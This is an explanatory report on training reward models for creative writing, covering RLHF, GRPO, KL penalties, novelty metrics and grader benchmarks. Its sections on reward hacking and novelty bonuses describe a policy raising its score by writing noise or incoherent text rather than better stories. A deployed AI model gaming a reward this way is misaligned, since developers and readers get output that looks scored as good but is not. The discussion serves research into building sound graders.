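# Reward models for creative writing: rewarding originality without rewarding noise

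## What is a reward model, and why is creative writing hard for one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text. Developers use it to train a language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the reward model learned to score from human judgements, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback if an AI system supplied the judgements.

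Researchers tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to language, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to "hard-to-specify problems", where people have preferences they cannot easily express. Creative writing is a fairly pure example, because most readers can pick the better of two short stories at least some of the time, but nobody has a formula for doing it.

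In this report, the *policy* is the language model being trained, and a *grader* is the reward model or anything else that does the same job.

### One story prompt, from draft to update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A prompt like this can be used at three points in training.

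In the first stage, a contractor writes a bear story by hand, and OpenAI trains its base model, GPT-3, to imitate demonstrations like this one, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the policy's starting point. In the second stage, the model writes between four and nine bear stories and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI trains the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to predict which outputs people prefer. In the third stage, the policy writes a bear story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards stories that score well. This stage uses about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

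Nobody reads the stories in the final stage, so a mistake in the grader directly affects the policy. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's stories and retraining the grader on them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons used outputs from earlier models trained only to imitate demonstrations, so the grader had seen relatively few stories like those the later policy wrote.

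Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. The pairs carry the same information about taste under both methods. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for models with public weights.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Contractors rank stories, and do not mark them out of ten, because marks are inconsistent: one person's seven is another's five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing people two outputs and asking only which is better. The grader still has to produce a number for each story, and the usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every text has a score $r$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first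 text:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the grader gives one bear story 1.2 and another 0.7. The formula turns the gap of 0.5 into a probability of about 0.62. If a hundred contractors compared the stories, the grader predicts that about 62 would choose the first.

Training compares that prediction with what a contractor actually chose. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the winner:

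$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{winner preferred to loser})$$

If the contractor chose the first story, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. If the contractor chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97, and the correction to the grader is larger. Ranking four stories yields six such pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero by hand, at the average score of the human demonstrations. A story's score of 1.2 is therefore uninformative on its own. Because the two texts in a pair always answer the same prompt, the training also gives no direct reason to trust a comparison between the scores of a bear story and a frog story written for different prompts.

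### Graders that write out a verdict

A Bradley-Terry grader returns a number and no reasons. A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write its verdict in words, sometimes after written reasoning. For example, it might write that the second story is better because the seal has a motive. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to do the same, with no training for the task. Lambert puts the two under one heading, and people in the field use the terms loosely, but the difference in training matters for knowing whose judgements the grader has learned.

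LLM judges come from a different area of research, the evaluation of finished systems. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are nearly the same thing, since both take in a text and return a measure of how good it is, but that the two research communities seldom cite each other. For creative writing, this means that a judge built to rank finished models can provide the training signal for the next one with very little extra work.

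Judges can also work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of principles, and the critiques are used in training. This needs less human labelling, but the quality of the trained model then depends on the quality of the principles. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one, and Lambert classes rubrics as AI feedback written for a particular prompt. For the bear story, the criteria might be whether the bear gets home, whether the friendship changes anything, and whether the ending follows from what came before. The grader then adds up the scores. Because the criteria are written down, anyone can see and dispute them. But a story gets no credit for a virtue that nobody listed, and an item such as "is the story original?" still leaves the judge with the hard question of what counts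 as original.

### What the policy learns from four scores

InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second large network to estimate how well the policy is likely to score on each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute and has been adopted in much later work. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the network's estimate. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

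Suppose the policy writes four bear stories and the grader scores them 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.60.

| Story | Score | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | +0.8 | +1.32 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.32 |

The update makes each word in stories A and B more probable given the text before it, and each word in C and D less probable, in proportion to the story's advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one batch can change the policy. In the basic version, every word in a story receives the story's advantage, so a good image in story D becomes less probable along with the rest of the story.

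GRPO suits reward models, as *DeepSeekMath* observes, because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question and GRPO uses only such comparisons. Two features of the arithmetic matter for fiction, though. First, an advantage measures rank within the group, so GRPO reinforces the least bad of four bad stories. Second, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. If the four scores are 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, the advantages of the top and bottom stories are +1.41 and −1.41, slightly larger than in the table, although the scores are almost identical. Even if the hundredth of a point is grader noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as it would from a large difference. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy update, notes that the value of the estimate depends on group size and on how much the rewards vary. It also cites a finding that standard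 GRPO has a bias that can favour longer responses. This bias comes from the algorithm, regardless of how the grader scores length.

Most versions of the training objective also contain a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In InstructGPT's version the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ and a story $y$ is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

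where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price. If the policy has become a hundred times likelier to write a certain story than the starting model was, that story costs β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. GRPO charges for the same drift in a separate term of its loss, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

The KL penalty guards against *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This can happen because the grader is an imperfect stand-in for readers. It is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and so near the kind of text on which the grader's scores deserve some trust. But the penalty is calculated from probabilities alone, without regard to merit. It penalizes a brilliant departure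 from the starting model's habits exactly as much as an equally improbable string of nonsense, so it discourages good new writing along with noise.

### No answer key

In mathematics, the grader can be a few lines of code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. For a program, the developer can run tests. Lambert calls this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He treats it as a separate stage from preference training, which he describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to measure. Some researchers who use verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning. Omitting it is less risky when drifting away from the starting model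 cannot cause the checker to accept a wrong answer.

A program could check that the bear story includes a bear, a beach, a seal and a return, but a dull story would pass those checks as easily as a good one. There is no answer key for the rest. Comparing the text with a reference story would be a mistake, because the closest match would be a copy. Researchers once trained text generators to maximize word overlap with a reference text, and Gehrmann recounts that the generators ended up producing disfluent text that scored well. He says that no single number can represent the value of a piece of generated language.

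Many different stories can also be equally good answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning, the majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Concentrating on those answers is useful in mathematics, where every correct solution reaches the same answer, but a hundred users who ask for a story about a bear have no reason to want the same one.

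A reward model's error rate is also harder to measure for fiction than for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* cites a carefully annotated dataset of solution steps in which about 20% of the labels are wrong, and warns that existing algorithms rely completely on the reward signal. People can count those errors because each step is either correct or incorrect. They can check a grader of fiction only against the judgments of other readers, who disagree. On InstructGPT's broad mix of tasks, the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

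This is why the problem interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their users and developers intend. Many of their goals are things people can recognise, though imperfectly, but cannot write down. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be honest but found no clear way to measure honesty in a text generator. They measured the truthfulness of its statements instead, and conceded that this captures only a small part of what they meant. In stories, the gap between goal and measure is wide and failures are easy to see. Stories are also more than a fringe use. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, against about 18% for classification and question answering, although generation includes plenty of text that is not fiction.

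### What "creative" means

Rewarding creative writing requires defining it. In *Creativity and Machine Learning*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) count more than a hundred definitions of creativity in the literature. Most psychologists who adopt one use some form of the definition that creativity requires originality and effectiveness, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition in a 2012 article of that name. The wording of the second requirement varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate" among the alternatives, all of which mean that the new thing must also be valuable.

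Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist whose criteria are common in computing, added surprise as a third condition. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. *Automating Creativity* (Huang and Rust, 2024) distinguishes novelty, which compares a work with existing works, from surprise, which compares it with what the person judging it expected. A plot common in Icelandic sagas can surprise a reader who has never read one. Huang and Rust also insist that a work must meet all three conditions, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A page of random words is new and surprising, but it isn't creative because it has no value.

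Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that a generative model learns to produce data that resemble its training data as closely as possible. A language model therefore starts with no preference for novelty. In the loop above, the obvious place to add one is the reward.

In the standard two-part definition of creativity, "originality" means only newness, and the other part covers value. In this report, *novelty* means a measured difference between a text and a stated set of other texts, and *originality* means novelty that a competent reader finds meaningful in the work. *Quality* is how good the writing is apart from how new it is. *Noise* is text that differs from other text in ways that give the reader nothing, so it can be very novel without being original. A computer can calculate novelty once someone has chosen the comparison texts and the measure, but judging originality still requires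 a reader. Kim and Runco acknowledge in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that even the widely accepted two-part definition has proved hard to turn into a scoring rule.

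## Why can originality not simply be measured and rewarded?

Researchers have proposed several measures of novelty, and some capture something that readers value, but noise often scores higher than good writing. Adding such a measure to the grader's score would be the simplest way to reward originality, but training would then push the policy towards whatever scores highest.

### Surprisal

The *surprisal* of a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it, in view of the words before it:

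$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A word with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprisal, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. Researchers often report *perplexity* instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the text's average surprisal. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so published figures are usually per token.

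Surprisal is high where a text departs from the usual. If the bear in a story brushes his shadow, "shadow" has much higher surprisal than "teeth" would have had. But a text that uses the model's least probable word at every step has the highest surprisal of all, and random words also score very high.

Suppose someone draws words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a language model gives every word the same probability, each has a surprisal of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. If the model favours some words, it must give others less probability, because the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm makes the total rise in surprisal for those other words larger than the total fall for the favoured ones, so the average over the vocabulary goes up. Random words therefore have an average surprisal of at least 15.6 bits under any language model, however good.

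Ordinary prose carries far less information per word. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an average perplexity of 7.03 for plot synopses by people and 7.36 for those by language models, or about 2.8 and 2.9 bits per token. Even if every word took two tokens, a synopsis would carry less than six bits per word.

Those figures also show how poorly surprisal separates good writing from bad. The researchers had labelled the human synopses creative and the models' synopses uncreative. This rule is crude, but annotators who compared random pairs from the study's datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time. The "uncreative" synopses had slightly higher perplexity, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people to rate 200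 short stories on eleven qualities. Half the stories came from a Reddit forum and half from five recent language models. Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost every quality, so if anything, readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. The strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness.

A surprisal bonus would also undo the KL penalty on drifting away from the starting model. If the bonus uses the starting model's probabilities and has the same weight β as the penalty, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

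$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} = r - \beta \log \pi$$

This leaves the grader's score plus a bonus for the policy's own unpredictability, with no term that keeps the policy writing English. With β at 0.04, a policy that writes random words gets a bonus of about 43 points per hundred words, compared with about 8 for one that writes prose at a perplexity of 7. The four bear stories in the earlier example differed by only 1.6 points from best to worst, so to offset that gap, a grader would have to penalize gibberish far more than it ever penalizes a bad story.

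### Word sequences that nobody has written

A second way to measure novelty is to look for a text's phrases in a large collection of existing writing. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, did this with the *Creativity Index*. It starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness, written $U_L$, which is the share of a text's words that belong to no run of L or more words found in the reference corpus. In the usual setting, the index adds up these shares for every L from 5 to 12:

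$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{L=5}^{12} U_L(x)$$

The corpus was RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. Excerpts from human-written books scored 52% higher on average than fiction by language models, most of them from the ChatGPT generation. The gap was 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Models scored about 30% lower after RLHF. Among human-written books, classic literature scored 22% higher than young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*.

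The index only counts matching strings, although its ranking looks like one by literary merit. A text gets the highest possible score, 8, when none of its five-word runs appear in the corpus, and random words almost always get that score. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-word runs, while a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly the size of RedPajama, can contain at most about 1.4 trillion. The chance that a random run appears in the corpus is therefore less than one in a hundred billion.

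*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether expert readers find new phrases creative. The researchers recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages by the language models OLMo and OLMo-2. These models' training data is public and searchable, so the researchers could calculate how unusual each phrase was compared with that data. The writers judged whether a highlighted phrase made sense on its own, worked in context, and was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria, which is close to what *originality* means in this report. The study collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up on newer models.

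Each standard deviation increase in a phrase's novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer found it creative. But in the most novel quarter of phrases, about 91% of judgements were that the phrase was not creative, and 79% of the distinct phrases were not found creative by any annotator. Negative judgements were common overall, since the writers marked only about 7% of the highlighted phrases as novel. A quarter of the phrases that somebody did find creative were below average in novelty. Rewarding phrase novelty would therefore beat chance, but about ten misses would be rewarded for every hit, even before the policy learned to exploit the measure.

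In the study's examples, a line's phrase novelty score does not match how well the line works. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" scored low, but an annotator praised it as vivid and foreshadowing. "You're the ugliest woman I've ever seen" uses only ordinary word sequences, but it startled a reader because it interrupted a bland account of a date. A line by GPT-5 about morning blessings spoken "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high but did not fit its context.

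In the models' writing, more novel phrases were also less likely to make sense in context. Saakyan and colleagues found no such link in the *New Yorker* passages. With each standard deviation of novelty, the odds that a phrase made sense fell by about 38% for OLMo-2 and about 16% for the older and smaller OLMo. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same tendency, but with only five passages each, the result could be chance. This is a correlation across phrases, and nobody in the study trained a model for novelty. Still, it suggests that a policy could raise its phrase novelty most easily by writing things that do not fit the context.

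The evidence on the Creativity Index is mixed. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues, however, found that it helped predict whether expert writers preferred a trained writer's imitation of a famous author or a language model's. One possible explanation is that the index mainly detects machine prose, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues found it does very well. If so, it would help predict experts' choices when they prefer the human passage, but would help little with Tutone's readers, who rated the human and machine stories about equally on most qualities. The index also depends on its settings. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports that the gap between two texts can change by a factor of two when the range of L goes from 5–7 to 5–11.

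### Distance between embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A novelty reward could use the distance from a new story to a typical story for the same prompt, or to its nearest neighbour in a collection. This improves on string matching because a familiar plot told in new words gains little. But the easiest way to get far from other bear stories is to stop writing about bears, so even instructions for descaling a kettle would score well.

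Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had 36 people compare stories with a baseline story by the same model. Embedding distance from the baseline had no clear relation to how novel people found a story, but the more distant stories were less coherent. Tutone and colleagues measured the average distance between the sentences within one story, which is greatest when every sentence changes the subject. This distance tended to be higher in stories that readers found less creative.

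### Turning up the temperature

Developers can also get less predictable text without any reward, by changing how a finished model picks its words. The model gives each candidate word a raw score $z_i$, and a setting called the *temperature*, $T$, controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of two words from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature keeps rising, all words approach equal probability, and the output approaches the random draw from 50,000 words.

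People often call temperature the creativity setting, and Peeperkorn and colleagues tested whether it is. They gave Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. The baseline was a story written by always choosing the most probable word. Each participant rated five of the other 31 stories. For each unit of temperature, rated novelty rose by about 0.31 on a five-point scale, and difficulty in following the story rose by about 0.24. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories were or on how well their sentences connected.

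Participants found slightly more novelty and slightly less coherence at higher temperatures. The effects might have been larger if the researchers had not restricted the model to its 50 most likely words at each step, which kept its output far from noise even at the highest temperature. The participants also agreed only moderately about novelty, and the study covered a single prompt and a model that is now several generations old. Lu, Sclar and colleagues got a similar result with ChatGPT. Its Creativity Index did not change significantly when they told it to be bold and creative, or when they separately let it choose from a wider range of words.

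### The noisy television

Researchers who build curious agents ran into the problem of rewarding noise long before anyone trained a language model on stories. An agent in a maze or a video game may go a long time without any reward, so its designers give it an extra reward for reaching situations that it cannot predict. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives one version of this reward as

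$$R(s, a, s') = -\log q(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the agent's action, $s'$ what happens next and $q$ the agent's model of the world. This is surprisal, with events in place of words.

If the maze contains a television that shows random images, the agent stops exploring and watches it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the reward for looking along a corridor fades as the agent's predictions improve, but the reward for watching the television continues because the agent never gets better at predicting the next random image. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. It also describes a later experiment in which researchers gave an agent a remote control, so that the agent's own actions could produce the noise. A policy with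 a surprisal bonus can also produce its own noise, because it writes the text that earns the bonus.

A later method, random network distillation, rewards an agent for finding scenes that look unfamiliar, whether or not it could have predicted them. This works if the television flips between a few images, since they soon become familiar. But *BAMDP Shaping* points out that an endless series of new images could still trap the agent. The Creativity Index has the same weakness, because random words can form unfamiliar phrases endlessly.

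### Surprise as learning

The television is unpredictable, but the agent learns nothing from it. Two older ideas turn that observation into a definition of surprise.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the change that an observation makes to an observer's beliefs. Let $P(M)$ be the observer's beliefs about how the world works before seeing some data $D$, and $P(M \mid D)$ the beliefs afterwards. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

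$$S(D) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(M \mid D) \,\|\, P(M)\big)$$

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells their example of random static, or snow, on an untuned television. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer is 99% sure of seeing a programme and gives static a probability of 1%. The first frame of static raises that 1% to almost 100%, which is a Bayesian surprise of about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The next frame barely changes the viewer's belief, so the Bayesian surprise drops to about zero. The surprisal stays huge, however. If the screen has 10,000 pixels and each is black or white at random, every frame carries 10,000 bits of surprisal.

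The same arithmetic works for a murder mystery. Suppose a reader thinks the gardener and the butler are equally likely to be guilty. A sentence about soil on the carpet is eight times as probable if the gardener did it, so the reader's confidence in the gardener's guilt rises from 50% to 89%, and the Bayesian surprise is about half a bit. Ten random words have a surprisal of at least 156 bits on average, but they are equally improbable whoever did it, so the reader learns nothing about the murder from them. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes the general point that data improbable under both of an observer's models do not help to choose between them.

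Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a reward for learning to describe the same data more briefly. If an observer needs $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ bits to store what it has seen so far, and $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ bits after learning something, the reward is the saving:

$$\text{progress} = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Suppose a reader needs 600 bits to encode a poem on a first reading. She then notices that every fourth line is a refrain and needs only 450 bits, so she has made 150 bits of progress. Forty random words take about 624 bits both times, because there is no pattern to find. A poem she knows by heart takes almost no bits either time. Schmidhuber argues that such progress explains much of the appeal of art, music and jokes, and he equates interest with the steepness of the learning curve.

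Either definition would get the agent away from the television, but neither provides a ready-made reward for stories, because both depend on a model of the reader. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) criticises surprisal for ignoring what people already believe, but a developer would have to specify those beliefs to fix this for fiction. The murder mystery needed only two theories, while a real reader also has beliefs about the narrator's honesty, the genre, and what people are like. A developer could use a second language model in place of the reader and measure how much its predictions change after each sentence, but the result would describe that model, which has read far more than any person. A large network can also memorise a random string, and would then appear to have made progress on it unless the calculation penalises the memory it used.

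A deeper difficulty is that a pattern can be learnable without meaning anything. If the number of words in each sentence of the bear story followed the sequence of prime numbers, a reader who spotted this could compress the story, but the story would be no better. Bayesian surprise has a similar problem, because a policy rewarded for changing beliefs could reveal on one page that the seal is a spy, and on the next that the bear dreamt it. Readers also go back to favourite poems even when they know exactly what comes next. Schmidhuber's theory could explain this if rereaders are still finding new patterns, and they may be, but a developer would then need to know which patterns those are.

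### Three sentences about a bear

At the end of the bear story from the previous section, the bear has to leave his new friend. Here are three ways to write it:

- **Plain:** "The bear was sad to leave, and he walked home slowly."
- **Fresh:** "The bear walked home backwards, so as to keep the seal in sight."
- **Scrambled:** "Sight backwards the to home seal so bear as in keep walked the."

Suppose the reference corpus contains two runs of words from the plain sentence, "was sad to leave and" and "and he walked home slowly", and one from the fresh sentence, "so as to keep the", but no other run of five or more words from any of the three sentences. Then at L = 5, 2 of the 11 words in the plain sentence are unique, compared with 8 of the 13 in the fresh sentence and all 13 in the scrambled one.

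| | Plain | Fresh | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | lowest | middle | highest |
| L-uniqueness at L = 5 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance from the plain sentence (average of word vectors) | 0 | above 0 | same as fresh |
| Temperature likeliest to produce it | low | medium | very high |
| Bayesian surprise about the bear's feelings | substantial | substantial | about zero |
| Does it make sense? | yes | yes | no |
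| Is it original? | no | yes | no |

Surprisal and L-uniqueness rank the scrambled sentence first. The simplest embedding, which averages one fixed vector per word, cannot distinguish the fresh sentence from the scrambled one because they contain the same words. Newer embedding models account for word order, but that does not guarantee where they will place nonsense. Bayesian surprise rejects the scrambled sentence but does not rank the fresh one above the other coherent sentence, since the reader learns from both that the bear does not want to go. The fresh sentence is better because the reader has to work this out from what the bear does. To reward that, the observer model would need beliefs about how stories usually convey feelings, as well as about the bear.

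### New to whom?

The choice of comparison texts can also decide the result. Any text in the reference corpus has a Creativity Index of zero, so a page of Hemingway would count as completely unoriginal because the web is full of copies of it. Lu, Sclar and colleagues had to remove every document that copied or quoted the human text they were scoring. They had the opposite problem with GPT-4, which had learned from private data and from web pages up to two years newer than their corpus. Phrases it had learned from those sources would have looked original. To compare GPT-4 with human authors, they built a substitute corpus from text by three other language models, and the human authors scored 30% higher against that corpus.

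A developer could mean several things by "new", including new to the model and new to literature. Surprisal under the starting model measures the first directly, but rewarding it would mean that a policy that has seen few Icelandic sagas earns a reward for a stock saga plot. Boden draws a similar distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that nobody has had before. Checking whether an idea is new to literature would take a corpus of everything ever published, in every language, and a method that recognises an old idea in new words. Lu, Sclar and colleagues did part of this by counting close paraphrases as matches, and the human lead over models in fiction grew from 52% to 103%. This means some of what had looked new in the models' text was existing material in different words.

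In the third sense, a story is original if it is new to the reader. A story about a talking bear may be original to a child who has never read one but stale to an editor of children's books who has read many. When someone asks a chatbot for a bear story, its originality in this sense depends on which stories that person has already read, and no developer has that information.

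## How well do learned graders agree with human readers?

A learned grader imitates people's choices between texts, so nobody has to define originality for it. Researchers usually test it on pairs of texts that it did not see in training and count how often it picks the one people preferred. Three recent benchmarks apply this kind of test to creative writing, and the results range from worse than guessing to 82% agreement. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers built and labelled the tests.

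### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its story pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to each other's prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. Two stories written for the same prompt make a pair, and the one with more upvotes is the winner.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens. The winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own upvotes and to have been posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

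Filtering the training pairs by posting time and length mattered more than the number of pairs. A small grader trained on 395,000 pairs without the posting-time filter levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length filter, levelled off at 70%.

With the filtered data, the best Bradley-Terry grader, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, reached 78% accuracy. The best generative reward model, which answered only "A" or "B", did about as well. Among LLM judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%, while two small open models scored between 58% and 60%. Training the generative reward model to write out its reasons before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%, or 74% according to another passage of the paper.

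Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to find out what voters reward. Winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or some wordplay. Losers tended to be dry or confusing, but they seldom lost because of bad grammar. The researchers also trained a simple model on 32 automatically discovered features of the stories, and it predicted the winner 61% of the time. Self-reference, such as breaking the fourth wall, and a protagonist's inner thoughts counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building counted against it. Some of these preferences reflect plausible literary virtues, but others may be habits of one forum. The researchers concede that votes also reflect humour, timing and the author's reputation.

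Little of what the grader learned from Reddit carried over to other collections. The researchers tested their best grader on five more sets of writing comparisons, mostly of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. A drop is unsurprising, because these tasks differ a good deal from choosing between two finished human stories. But a policy in training also produces machine-written text, so the grader would have to judge the kind of material it did poorly on here.

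### Pairs with the obvious mistakes removed

A grader could do well on many preference tests just by noticing errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to rule this out with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators then marked the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the marks differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

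The researchers tested seven reward models. Four of them return only a score, and three write out their reasoning first.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | no | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | no | 53.1% | 52.0% |
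| AceMath-7B | no | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | no | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the score-only graders' average of 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models, and suggests that judging subjective quality may require reasoning. But 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while 81.8% is the result of one model in one language. The other two reasoning graders scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the 62.6% scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a score-only grader. That score is far above chance on 1,200 pairs, so RM-Mistral-7B had learned something despite the low average for score-only graders.

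The results also probably contain an error. The English figures for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B match to the decimal in seven of eight genres and in the overall average, although the models differ in origin and size. The January 2026 version still contains both rows. Leaving them out raises the score-only average from 52.7% to 54.7%, so the overall result changes little. AceMath is also a grader for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about graders trained on writing.

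General-purpose judges averaged 53.9% agreement with the human annotators. The best of the fourteen judges in English was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators' choices on only 42% of the Chinese pairs. A rate that far below half on 600 pairs is unlikely to be chance, and suggests that o3's choices consistently depended on something the annotators did not value.

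Ying and colleagues emphasise that each grader's accuracy varies widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts. Some of this variation comes from small samples. The percentages imply about 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems, so AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry means two right answers out of eleven. The result for scripts is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them. They seem to share a preference that ran against the annotators'.

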